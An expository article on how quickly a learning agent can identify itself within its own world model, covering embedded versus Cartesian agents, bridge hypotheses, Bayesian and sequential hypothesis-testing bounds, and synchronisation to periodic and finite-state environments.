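# How Quickly a Learning Agent Can Identify Itself in the World It Models

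## What does it mean for an agent to find itself in its own model?

A learning agent, which can be an animal, a robot or a computer program, builds a model of its surroundings from observations and uses that model to choose actions. This world model includes anything inside the agent that helps it predict what will happen next. Since the agent is part of the world, a full world model has to include a self-model, the part that describes the agent. The agent also needs to know which part of the model is the self-model, much as a shopper needs a "you are here" mark on a shopping centre map.

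Suppose a warehouse robot has an accurate live plan of the warehouse, on which it and nineteen identical robots appear as moving dots. It cannot use the plan to steer until it knows which dot moves when it turns its own wheels. Philosophers, roboticists and computer scientists have studied versions of this problem, and in some versions they can calculate how many observations or actions the agent needs to identify itself. No known theorem gives this number for every agent that is part of its world, partly because it is hard to say what such an agent has to find.

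### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Most mathematical theories of learning avoid the difficulty by keeping the agent out of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses two characters to explain the alternative. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

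Emmy is a robot inside the world it acts on. Alexei can poke his universe and watch what happens, whereas Emmy, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "is the universe poking itself". Emmy has no clearly marked input and output channels. It is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, and can reason about those parts and change them.

Alexei is a Cartesian agent, which means that it stands outside its environment and is connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that the environment it acts in also computes it and can change it. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) takes the name "Cartesian" from René Descartes, who held that mind and body affect each other but can exist apart. The distinction matters for learning because a Cartesian view of itself limits which hypotheses an agent can consider. A program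 with this view can consider any hypothesis about what its sensors will report next, but it can't represent a pill that erases its memory or a volcano that destroys it, because neither effect comes through its input channels.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise account of what it takes for a world to contain an agent, for worlds that can run any computation and in which every location follows the same local rule. Conway's Game of Life is one such world. It is a grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells. Some cells hold its input, some its internal state and some its output, and the same rule that updates the rest of the grid carries out the agent's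 computation.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent is equivalent to a conventional one interacting with a partly hidden environment if its input cells are the only outside cells that can affect its internal state over some number of steps. So the Cartesian picture is a special case of the embedded one. It holds as long as the world can affect the agent's internal state only through its senses, a condition that direct physical damage, such as a hammer blow, would break.

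Their definition takes the view of an observer who can see the whole grid and draw a line around the patch, which the agent in the patch cannot do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem from the agent's side. Its embedded agent holds beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It has to resolve its uncertainty about itself using the same evidence and the same rule it uses for everything else.

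### How evidence moves belief

The agent updates its beliefs using Bayes' law. A hypothesis is a description of the world specific enough to determine the probability of each observation the agent might make. The prior is the probability the agent assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. To compute the posteriors, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the actual observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

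Bensinger gives an example in which two programs, Alice and Everett, take turns sending each other a single bit. Alice has four hypotheses about Everett: it always sends 0, it always sends 1, it repeats Alice's bit, or it reverses Alice's bit. Each has a prior of 25%. Alice sends 1 and Everett answers 1. This rules out "always 0" and "reverses", leaving "always 1" and "repeats" at 50% each.

Log loss measures how badly Alice predicted that answer. It is minus the logarithm of the probability Alice had given to what happened, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident mistake. Before Everett answered, Alice gave the answer 1 a probability of ½, because two of its four hypotheses implied it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit.

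There is a simple account to be kept here. Whichever hypothesis is true, it began at ¼, which is two bits short of certainty. Alice has since lost one bit in prediction, and the truth stands at ½, one bit short of certainty. Whenever the true hypothesis leaves nothing to chance, the books balance in this way:

total log loss so far = log₂(1/prior of the truth) − log₂(1/posterior of the truth).

It follows that Alice can lose at most two bits in all. Demski and Garrabrant give the general form of this limit, in which a Bayesian learner does worse than a given hypothesis over any run of evidence by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. But the equation also implies that, in a world without chance, an agent that no longer makes errors is no longer learning which hypothesis is true.

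### What a complete description leaves out

Philosophers have a stock of cases suggesting that an agent with a perfect description of the world could still have something to learn about itself. Many of them appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that somebody was making a mess. In another of Perry's cases, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building, but still does not know who he is or which aisle he is standing in. In a third case, a professor knows all along that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up to go only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

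David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna while the other lives on the coldest and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that the content of a belief must be more fine-grained than a description of a world. Philosophers often model such content using centred worlds, each of which combines a world, a time and an individual. A complete third-person description specifies the world, but not which time is the present or which individual the believer is.

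Self-location is the fact of which place, time, body or process in a modelled world is the agent's own. For an embedded agent this divides into three things that can come apart, as they do for a delivery robot whose controlling program runs on a server in another city:

- **The body or channel it controls.** Several robots may be on the street, and only one turns left when the program issues the command. Perry's mistake in the supermarket was of this kind.
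- **Its place and time.** The program may know which robot is its own and not know which street the robot is on. If the video link lags by two seconds, it may also be wrong about when the scene in front of the camera took place.
- **The process that computes it.** No landmark on the street shows that the thinking happens in a rack of machines a hundred kilometres away. Aristotle believed that the brain cooled the blood, so a person can know his body, his address and the date and still be wrong about which organ does his thinking.

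Some philosophers doubt that cases like Lingens's show much. If he believes he is the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading that biography, he can work out where he is from the ordinary fact that this man is on the sixth floor. The storyteller has to add duplicates to block this inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that intuitions about such odd cases are a poor basis for theory. Defenders answer that the fact helps Lingens only because he already believes that he himself is the man in the plaid shirt. They also use less strange cases, such as two hikers who agree on every fact about a bear attack but act differently. The one under attack curls up while the other runs for help.

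The objection is more useful than damaging to the question of how long self-location takes, because it describes how an agent would locate itself. The agent would find a description that fits only one thing in its model, then check that description against its sensory input. How much checking it needs depends on how many near-duplicates the model contains. Duplicates are less unusual for software than for people, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that an environment sufficiently larger than the agent may contain other copies of it.

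### Bridge hypotheses

Checking a world model against the senses requires a link between them, because the model describes objects such as tiles, atoms or robots, while the senses deliver something like patches of colour. A bridge hypothesis provides this link by specifying which events in the modelled world are the agent's own observations and actions.

Bensinger uses a toy agent, Cai, whose model of the world is a grid of white, grey and black tiles that change over time under fixed laws. Cai senses only the colours cyan, magenta and yellow, four at a time. In the simplest version, Cai's self-model is a black tile at the centre of the grid, and its bridge hypothesis connects the four colours to the four tiles that touch that tile. For example, black tiles might look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, with the colours arriving in the order south, west, north, east. Without such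 a rule, Cai could not use the colours it senses as evidence for or against its model of the tiles.

Cai needs evidence to find even this bridge. There are 24 ways to match four positions in the stream to four neighbouring tiles and six ways to match three colours to three shades, which makes 144 candidates. If Cai knew the tiles and their laws perfectly and began with all 144 equally likely, it would need a little over seven bits of information to identify the right one. One observation is never enough, because with four neighbours and only three shades, at least two neighbours look the same at any moment, and Cai cannot tell which is which until their shades differ.

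Real agents do not know the laws of their world in advance, so they must infer them together with the bridge, and making one more complicated can make the other simpler. Suppose that a uniform bridge fits Cai's colours only if the laws of tile change are full of exceptions. A bridge with one exception, under which a grey tile to the north looks black, might fit the same colours with a single simple law. Both combinations fit everything Cai has seen, but they lead to different predictions. An agent therefore needs a prior over bridges that is strict enough to stop it from making any theory of the world fit its observations, but loose enough that it does not conclude that the world looks exactly like its own sensations. Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, lists choosing a reasonable prior among the open problems.

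Cai also needs a bridge to its own hardware. In a richer version, Cai is a block of tiles with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. It can learn to link its perceptions to the sensor, its decisions to the motor, and its beliefs and goals to other parts of the block. Bensinger contrasts this with a Cartesian Cai, whose hypotheses concern only the patterns of change that produce colours. If an anvil is about to fall on the block, the Cartesian version may predict that the colours will continue afterwards. An agent cannot represent its perceptions as ending until it has a bridge to the process that computes the agent.

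Minds may not really be split up this way. Demski and Garrabrant remark that one doesn't imagine babies learning with separate stores for introspection, physics and a bridge between them. They add that each hypothesis in such a scheme describes the world from outside, which is strange for an agent inside it. The scheme is still useful for studying how quickly an agent identifies itself, because it turns "which of these is me?" into a list of rival hypotheses, and we can count the evidence for or against each one.

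### Soares's three questions

Naturalised induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains and computes the learner. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked what it would take to state this problem as exactly as mathematicians have stated the Cartesian one. His standard was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting a sequence that any computer program might have produced. In that setting the agent sits outside the environment and reads one bit per turn, and three choices fix the whole problem. The possible environments are all Turing machines, which are idealised computers that write symbols on a tape. The score on each one is

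S = Σₜ [ Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ) ],

where Mₜ is the bit that appeared on turn t and Aₜ is the probability that the agent had given to a 1. One of the two terms is always zero, and the other is the log loss with its sign reversed. The weight of each environment is 2 to the power −k, where k is the number of bits in its description, so simple environments count for more. Soares found that an embedded agent reopens all three choices.

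*Which worlds count as containing the agent?* Almost no Turing machine has a given learning program running inside it, so it would be odd to test the program on all of them. The natural set is the machines that do embed it, but Soares knew of no satisfactory definition of "embed". The set must also include the real world, whose physics has surprised people before. Ten years later, Lewandowski and colleagues' patch of cells provided an answer for grid-like worlds.

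*How should anyone score it?* A Cartesian predictor can only predict, while an embedded one can also build a new sensor or change its surroundings to make them easy to predict, and it is unclear whether either deserves credit. Soares illustrates a related problem with scoring actions, using a game he calls Heating Up. A box holds ten prizes and allows each agent one. A clever agent could crack the box and take all ten, but this requires an enormous amount of computation, and the box destroys its contents if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. The reward therefore depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. The standard theory cannot express this, because in it the environment receives only the agent's actions. To score the agent, someone must first locate it in the environment and then decide what it could have done.

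The distribution over worlds should presumably still give simpler worlds more weight. But measuring simplicity requires a settled format for describing worlds, and nobody has one for "possible realities" in general.

A general theorem about self-location would need all three answers, because the search time depends on the candidates, the standard of success and the starting odds. Progress since 2015 has been partial. Meulemans and colleagues use a set of universes that includes every computable one and a prior that favours the simple ones, but their agents are idealised. The most direct way to adapt Solomonoff's method is to put one universal distribution over actions and percepts together. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that nobody appears to have analysed this approach in detail before. The results that give numbers all assume all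 three answers.

### Identification time, and two things that resemble it

Identification time is the number of observations or actions after which the agent's probability for its true self-location stays at or above a stated level. If pₙ is that probability after n observations and the level is 95%, the identification time is the smallest n for which pₙ and every later value are at least 0.95. If Alice sends 1 and then 0, the agent has identified Everett after two answers.

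The word "stays" is needed because, where observations involve chance, a lucky run can push the probability over the threshold and the next few observations can bring it back. For the same reason, the agent cannot tell from its own probability alone that the identification time has passed. An outside observer works out that time, usually as an average or as a bound that holds with high probability. It is counted in observations or actions, so it does not measure how much computation each update takes.

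It can also be infinite. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, and Soares describes a learner with limited computing power whose own existence has a prior of zero. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if no hypothesis on the agent's list is true, the posterior can swing between wrong hypotheses forever, even though the bound on prediction loss still holds. Theorists therefore often assume a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives the true world, including the agent, a probability above zero. According to Meulemans and colleagues, this assumption is enough for an embedded agent's predictions to converge to the true ones.

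Convergence of predictions is still weaker than identification. Suppose a robot is in one of two identical sealed rooms, each with a lamp that goes on and off on the same schedule, and has a complete and correct model of the building. It predicts the lamp with zero loss, but the probability it assigns to being in the east room stays at ½ even after a million observations, because the lamp behaves the same way in both rooms. Now suppose the model also includes the fact that an electrician will cut the power to the east room on Friday. Even after a week of perfect predictions, the robot can give only even odds on whether the lamp will light on Friday. It incurs one bit of loss on that prediction because it lacks one bit of information about its location.

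An agent can also act well without knowing what it controls. Suppose Alice's only goal is to receive 1s. After the first exchange, it can send 1 forever and receive 1 every time, and no strategy could do better. It will never learn whether the channel it controls determines Everett's answers or has no influence on them. Sending a single 0 would answer the question, but Bensinger notes that Alice has no reason to explore further.

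A wider range of goals changes this. If Alice sometimes has to obtain a 0, it must find out whether Everett copies. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result, that any agent able to generalise to a wide enough range of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Competence across many tasks is therefore evidence of knowledge, and it may well show that an agent has found the body it controls. It is weaker evidence that the agent has found the process that computes it, since an accurate model of the environment can leave that process out.

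## How many actions does it take to pick oneself out of a set of candidates?

In the simplest version of the problem, the agent has a short list of candidates. Suppose eight identical dots move about on a screen, and an agent has four buttons (up, down, left and right). It knows how the dots behave and that one of them responds to the buttons, but not which one. Researchers have given people and game-playing programs tasks of this kind. The example below uses invented numbers to show how quickly an ideal Bayesian reasoner would find its dot.

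### One update, step by step

Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for the hypothesis "I control dot i", and let Lᵢ be the probability, under that hypothesis, of everything the screen shows after a button press. Bayes' law gives

new pᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p₈L₈).

Each pᵢ starts at 1/8. Suppose the agent's dot always moves in the direction pressed, while each of the other seven moves in one of the four directions at random on every move. The agent presses "left" and dot 3 goes left. Under "I control dot 3", that dot was certain to go left and each of the others had a one in four chance of moving as it did, so L₃ is 1 × (¼)⁷. If dot 3 had gone any other way, L₃ would be zero. The factor (¼)⁷ is the same for every surviving hypothesis, so it cancels. If three dots went left, each of them has a probability of ⅓. The agent then presses "up". If only one of the three goes up, that is the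 dot the agent controls.

A distractor matches one command by chance a quarter of the time, and t commands in a row with probability 4⁻ᵗ. With seven distractors, 7 × 4⁻ᵗ of them on average still match after t commands.

| Moves | Expected false matches | Chance that no distractor still matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 97% |

The expected number of remaining distractors falls below 0.05 at the fourth move, but the agent will often finish sooner. The true dot never fails a test, so its probability never goes down, and the agent reaches its identification time when the last distractor fails. This takes about 2.4 moves on average.

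A longer list of candidates adds only a few moves, because each move removes about three-quarters of the remaining distractors. With a million dots, the expected number of false matches falls below 0.05 at the thirteenth move.

### When the dot sometimes disobeys

Now suppose the agent's dot moves as commanded only 55% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions, with a 15% chance of each. A wrong move now makes a dot less likely to be the agent's without ruling it out, because each move multiplies Lᵢ by 0.55 if dot i matched the command and by 0.15 if it did not. A match therefore multiplies Lᵢ by 0.55/0.15, or about 3.7, times as much as a miss does, and the agent only needs to count matches. A dot that leads another by four matches is about 181 times as probable.

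To see how fast the lead grows, compare the agent's dot with one distractor. The odds between them change only on moves where exactly one of the two matches. The agent's dot is the one that matches on 0.55 × 0.75, or 41.25%, of moves, and the distractor is the one on 0.45 × 0.25, or 11.25%. Each such move adds or subtracts ln(0.55/0.15) ≈ 1.30 from the logarithm of the odds. The average gain per move is

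(0.4125 − 0.1125) × 1.30 ≈ 0.39 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. This average is the distinguishing information. The general formula for it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)],

where P(y) is the probability of observation y under the true hypothesis, Q(y) is its probability under the rival, and the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero only if the two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, and otherwise it is positive. So evidence for the truth accumulates on average even though individual moves can mislead.

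How much evidence is enough? Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, give a stopping rule that keeps the risk of a wrong answer below a chosen limit. With eight equally likely candidates and a total error of at most 5%, the agent should stop when the leading dot is 7/0.05 = 140 times as probable as its closest rival. At that point the seven rivals together have at most 5% of the leader's probability, so the leader has just over 95% of the total. The logarithm of 140 is 4.94, and 4.94/0.39 is 12.7, so the agent needs about 13 moves. For N candidates and a tolerated error of δ, the same reasoning gives

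number of moves ≈ ln[(N − 1)/δ] / D.

Thirteen moves is optimistic, however, because it is roughly how long the agent's dot takes, on average, to build the necessary lead over one particular distractor. The dot has to lead all seven, and there is a good chance that one of them has matched unusually often by luck. The probability that the right dot leads every other dot by at least four matches is only about 20% after 13 moves and about 61% after 24. The formula gives the right order of magnitude and becomes more accurate as the tolerated error shrinks, but it doesn't guarantee how many moves a particular run will take.

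### A limit that no method can beat

Could a cleverer method of reading the screen need far fewer moves? Fano's inequality rules this out. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty can remain once someone has made a guess. The first part is whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, the second part is which of the other candidates is the true one. The observations must supply everything else, which gives

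number of moves ≥ [ln N − H(δ) − δ ln(N − 1)] / I.

Here ln N is the initial uncertainty, H(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and I is the most information one move can provide about which candidate is the true one. For eight dots and a 5% error, the numerator is 2.08 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 1.78 nats.

Scarlett and Cevher bound I from above by comparing each hypothesis with a single reference distribution. A convenient reference here is a screen on which all eight dots move at random. Each hypothesis's divergence from it is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.25) + 0.45 ln(0.15/0.25), or about 0.204 nats per move. Dividing 1.78 by this divergence gives 8.75, so no method with a fixed number of moves can reach 5% error in fewer than nine. This holds even if the agent chooses each button based on everything it has seen, provided that the outcome of each move depends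 only on the true hypothesis and the current command. A dot that got stuck against the edge of the screen would violate that condition.

The ceiling of 0.20 nats is about half the 0.39 nats in the earlier calculation, and the difference matters when there are many candidates. Against one particular distractor, the agent gains about 0.20 nats per move because its own dot matches its commands more often than chance, and another 0.19 because the distractor does not. The second kind of evidence is much less useful against a huge number of distractors, since at least one will have matched the commands by luck. With a million dots, the simple formula predicts about 43 moves, but Fano's inequality shows that at least 64 are necessary.

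A better estimate splits the search into two stages. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, prove a lower bound whose main terms are

(log N)/I + (log 1/δ)/D,

where I and D are the largest values that any action allows. The first term is the cost of narrowing a long list to a favourite, and the second is the cost of confirming the favourite. They extended this bound from work by Marat Burnashev on sending one of N messages over a noisy line when the sender can see what arrives. The resemblance is close, but Burnashev's sender knows the message and can choose signals to suit it. An agent looking for itself has to choose its actions without knowing the answer, which makes its task harder.

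### Stopping at the right moment

The agent can use fewer actions by deciding after each one whether it has seen enough. The standard method for two hypotheses is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed and described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The agent keeps a running total of the log odds and stops when the total crosses an upper boundary, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower boundary, which favours the other.

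In the noisy example with only two dots, an agent that stops as soon as one dot leads by three matches picks the wrong dot about 2% of the time and needs 9.6 moves on average. An agent that fixes the number of moves in advance would need about 22 to be equally reliable. The first agent needs fewer because it can stop early when the answer is clear. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low as this stopping rule's needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

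Wald's test does not choose what to observe. The agent with the buttons does, and this can matter more than when it stops.

### Why it helps to vary the buttons

If the distractors move purely at random, every button is equally informative. An agent that held down "left" would find its dot as fast as one that used all four buttons, because no distractor is more likely to move left than in any other direction. This may no longer hold if something else on the screen moves in a regular pattern.

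Suppose an agent must determine whether it controls a single dot. There are five hypotheses. Under one, the dot obeys the agent 55% of the time. Under the other four, the dot ignores the agent and favours up, down, left or right, moving that way 55% of the time. In every case, each of the other three directions has a 15% chance. If the agent always presses "down", a dot that obeys and a dot that favours down behave identically, so the distinguishing information between these two hypotheses is zero however many times the agent presses. Alice was in the same position in Bensinger's example, where she kept sending 1 and receiving 1.

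Pressing any other button separates those two hypotheses at 0.52 nats per move, but the agent then can't tell obedience from a different habit. If it uses all four buttons equally, each habit looks the same as obedience on a quarter of the moves, so it separates obedience from each habit at ¾ × 0.52 = 0.39 nats per move.

Herman Chernoff found the general rule for choosing actions. At each step, the agent takes the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and picks the mixture of actions that best separates it from its closest rival. As the tolerated error δ goes to zero, the average number of moves approaches

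ln(1/δ) / max_q min_j Σᵤ q(u) Dᵤ(i‖j).

Here q(u) is the share of moves that use action u, and Dᵤ(i‖j) is the distinguishing information for the true hypothesis i over a rival j when the agent takes action u. The minimum corresponds to the rival hardest to rule out, and the maximum to the mixture of actions that rules it out fastest. If the single dot obeys the agent, the best mixture uses the four buttons equally. If the leading hypothesis is that the dot favours down, the agent should press any button except "down".

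Nitinawarat and colleagues show that for more than two hypotheses no method can improve on this rate in the limit. Albert had already extended Chernoff's results to infinitely many possible states in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (1961). For error probabilities δ that are not close to zero, *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives a lower bound on the average number of moves: (1 − 2δ) ln[(1 − δ)/δ] divided by the same rate. At 5% error and 0.39 nats per move, the bound is 6.8 moves.

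Early on, an agent following Chernoff's rule may settle on a wrong favourite and keep choosing actions that cannot expose the mistake. Chernoff's original proof avoided this by assuming that every action separates every pair of hypotheses, which is false for the dot with habits. Nitinawarat and colleagues repair the rule by having the agent occasionally choose an action at random. Naghshvar and Javidi have the agent begin with actions that separate all the pairs, and concentrate on a favourite only once its probability passes a threshold above one half. Both repairs still need, for each pair, at least one action that separates it. Without one, the agent cannot tell those two candidates apart and can never finish.

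Choosing each action based on past observations can also save time when the number of observations is fixed. Nitinawarat and colleagues consider an event at one of three places, each with a sensor, and an observer who can query only one sensor at a time. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time, their formulas imply that an observer who always queries the place they currently suspect most needs only about three-quarters as many readings as one who follows the best schedule fixed in advance. This advantage requires at least three hypotheses, because with two and a fixed number of observations, repeating the most informative action works as well as any other plan in the long run.

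### Delay and imitation

Delay adds few moves if the agent allows for it. If the agent's dot is one of the eight and always obeys, but with a delay of anywhere from zero to four moves, the agent has 40 hypotheses, one for each combination of dot and delay. When it presses buttons at random, it needs five comparisons instead of four to bring the expected number of false matches below 0.05. It may have to wait up to four moves before the first comparison for the longest delay, so nine moves are enough.

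An agent that does not account for delay performs much worse. Its own dot appears to move at random, and the agent has a 75% chance of permanently ruling it out on the first move.

A distractor that imitates the agent takes more moves to rule out. When the agent's dot always obeys, a random distractor has less than a 5% chance of matching every command for three moves. If the distractor copies each command 90% of the time, that chance doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th move. Varying the commands helps against a distractor that copies perfectly but one move late, because its move doesn't match whenever the command changes. If the agent keeps pressing the same button, the two dots move identically after the first move.

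### When learning costs reward

All these calculations assume that every action uses the same amount of resources and that the agent's only goal is to find itself. Chernoff's rule makes the same assumption about resources. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) applies the rule to a system that has to find faulty processes by probing them. The rule always probes every process at once, which finishes quickly but uses a lot of resources.

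If the penalty for a wrong answer is small, the agent may do best to guess immediately. Naghshvar and Javidi penalize the agent one unit per move and L units for a wrong answer. When the list of candidates is very long and L is less than (log N)/I, the best policy is to guess at random without making any observations. With a million of the noisy dots, this threshold equals the penalty for about 68 moves, so an agent that would lose less than that by steering the wrong dot has little reason to find out which one it controls.

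An agent may also lack a reason to use some of its abilities. Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli (2019), in *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments*, study an outside observer who tries to work out which parameters of an agent's behaviour the agent can control. For each parameter, the observer tests whether the behaviour is significantly harder to explain with that parameter set to zero. If it is not, the agent may be unable to change the parameter or may have no use for it. For example, an agent that only has to reach the right-hand edge of a grid doesn't need to respond to its vertical position. They therefore change the environment so that the ability becomes useful. If the goal is the upper right corner, the agent has to take its vertical position into account, and the observer can see whether it does.

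## How long does it take to work out where one is, and when is it impossible?

The agent with the four buttons was looking for its own body, whereas a driverless shuttle that restarts after a power cut has to work out where it is. The shuttle has the route in memory and knows how everything along it behaves, but does not know which stop comes next.

Synchronisation means reaching certainty about the current state of an environment whose rules are already known. If that state includes the agent's own place or time, synchronising also tells the agent where or when it is. The results below assume that the agent's model is correct. The earlier ones, in which the agent does not choose its moves, also treat it as a Cartesian observer, which reads a stream of symbols without affecting it.

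### The price of being lost

Suppose the shuttle's route is a loop of three stops, two open (0) and one with a shelter (1), so its camera records 001001001… At the restart all three positions are equally likely, so the shuttle's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. A third of the time it comes to the shelter first, which identifies its position immediately. Otherwise it comes to an open stop, which leaves two possible positions and one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty after one stop is ⅔ × 1, or 0.667 bits. The second stop always determines the position, because each pair of consecutive stops occurs at only one point on the loop. On average the shuttle needs 1.67 stops to locate itself.

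Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, add up the uncertainty over the whole process and call the total the synchronisation information:

S = U(0) + U(1) + U(2) + …,

where U(L) is the average uncertainty about the state after L observations. For the shuttle, S = 1.585 + 0.667 + 0 ≈ 2.25. The unit is bits times observations, so being one bit short of certainty for three observations counts the same as being three bits short for one. Crutchfield and Feldman describe S as the information an agent must extract in order to synchronise. That is a little misleading, because the shuttle only ever gains 1.585 bits about its position. Feldman and Crutchfield (2002), in *Synchronizing to Periodicity*, give a better reading, in which S measures the average error of an observer that has to act before it has found its place.

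The same total can be reached from the statistics of the symbols alone. The block entropy H(L) is the uncertainty about a run of L symbols,

H(L) = −Σ Pr(s) log₂ Pr(s),

summed over every possible run s of that length. For the shuttle, H(0) is zero, H(1) is 0.918 bits, and from H(2) onwards the value stays at 1.585, because there are always exactly three equally likely runs. Three further quantities describe how H(L) grows:

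- **The entropy rate** h is the limit of H(L)/L. It is the unpredictability per symbol that remains however long the agent has watched, and for a repeating route it is zero.
- **The excess entropy** E is the limit of H(L) − hL, which for the shuttle is 1.585 bits. It equals the total extra log loss that an agent suffers because it started out lost.
- **The transient information** T is the sum of E + hL − H(L) over all L from zero upwards. For the shuttle this is 1.585 + (1.585 − 0.918) ≈ 2.25, the same as S.

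Extra loss adds more to T the later it comes. The shuttle's extra loss averages 0.918 bits at the first stop and 0.667 bits at the second, so T is 1 × 0.918 + 2 × 0.667, which is again 2.25.

S and T differ once chance enters. In an order-R Markov environment, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last R symbols, and that block of R symbols is the state. Crutchfield and Feldman's theorem for this case is

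S = T + R(R + 1)h/2.

The extra term comes from symbols the agent has not yet seen. Part of its uncertainty about them is due to chance, which contributes h bits per symbol. The number of unseen symbols starts at R and falls by one with each observation until it reaches one, and these counts add up to R(R + 1)/2.

Crutchfield and Feldman's *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (2003) includes an example with R = 1, in which the environment never produces two 0s in a row and chooses the symbol after a 1 by tossing a fair coin. Here h is ⅔ of a bit and T is about 0.25, so S is about 0.92. The agent knows the state after one symbol, but it keeps losing ⅔ of a bit per symbol forever because knowing the state doesn't help it predict a coin toss.

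The theorem covers only environments whose state the agent can determine from the last R symbols. Where the state is hidden, synchronisation can be far harder at the same entropy rate. In another of the paper's examples, the environment prints the results of two fair coin tosses, then prints 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The entropy rate is again ⅔ of a bit, but T is about 9.4. The agent has to find its place in the cycle of three by testing whether every third symbol follows from the two before it, and a wrong alignment passes each test half the time by chance.

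An agent can also wrongly assume that it is synchronised. Crutchfield and Feldman show that such an agent will underestimate h, and so take its environment to be more predictable than it is.

### Good landmarks and bad ones

Loops of the same length can differ a good deal in how easily an agent finds its place on them. With five stops and two kinds of stop, there are only three loops that differ in more than labelling or starting point:

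| Loop | Average observations to synchronise | Transient information T |
|---|---|---|
| 11000 | 2.4 | 4.07 |
| 10000 | 2.8 | 5.27 |
| 10101 | 3.2 | 4.87 |

The two measures give different answers about which loop is hardest. On 10000, a lucky agent sees the 1 immediately and knows where it is, while an unlucky one remains unsure among several positions. On 10101, the agent narrows down its position sooner but tends to remain unsure between the last two possibilities. An agent should therefore prefer 10000 if it can wait before acting and 10101 if it must act immediately.

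Feldman and Crutchfield calculated both measures for every two-symbol loop of up to 23 stops. On the fastest loops, an agent needs about log₂ P observations for P stops, the minimum possible when each observation has only two possible values. On the loop 00010111, every run of three symbols occurs exactly once, so three observations are always enough. On the slowest loops, the agent needs about ¾P. They inferred the formula for the slowest loops from a pattern in their results and do not prove that it holds beyond 23 stops. With 16 stops, the average number of observations ranges from 4 to 11.4, but typical loops are much closer to the fast end, with an average of 5.1.

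### Certainty and near-certainty

*Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2010) gives a general result for environments that have finitely many hidden states and can eventually get from any state to any other. The paper assumes that the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, so an agent that has identified the state can keep track of it from then on. It also assumes that any two states give different probabilities to at least one sequence of future symbols.

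One example process prints 1s in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, it chooses at random between printing a 0 and starting another pair. An agent that sees a 0 knows the state, but one that has seen only 1s can't tell whether the process is halfway through a pair. If the two choices are equally likely, the chance that the agent has seen only 1s is ⅔ after one symbol and ½ after two. It then halves every two symbols, and falls below 5% at the ninth.

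Travers and Crutchfield prove that the probability of being unsynchronised falls exponentially in every such environment where certainty is possible. If some run of symbols reveals the state, then from any state the environment has at least some fixed chance p of producing that run within the next n symbols. The probability that the agent is still unsynchronised after m stretches of n symbols is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ. They also give a quick test for whether certainty is possible. For every pair of states, one must be able to produce a run that the other cannot, or some run must lead from both to the same state.

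An environment that alternates between two biased coins fails this test. Either coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so an agent that doesn't know which coin comes next can never rule out either answer. Travers and Crutchfield's sequel, *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010), shows that the agent's average uncertainty still falls exponentially towards zero. The remaining doubt hardly matters if the agent only needs to be 95% sure.

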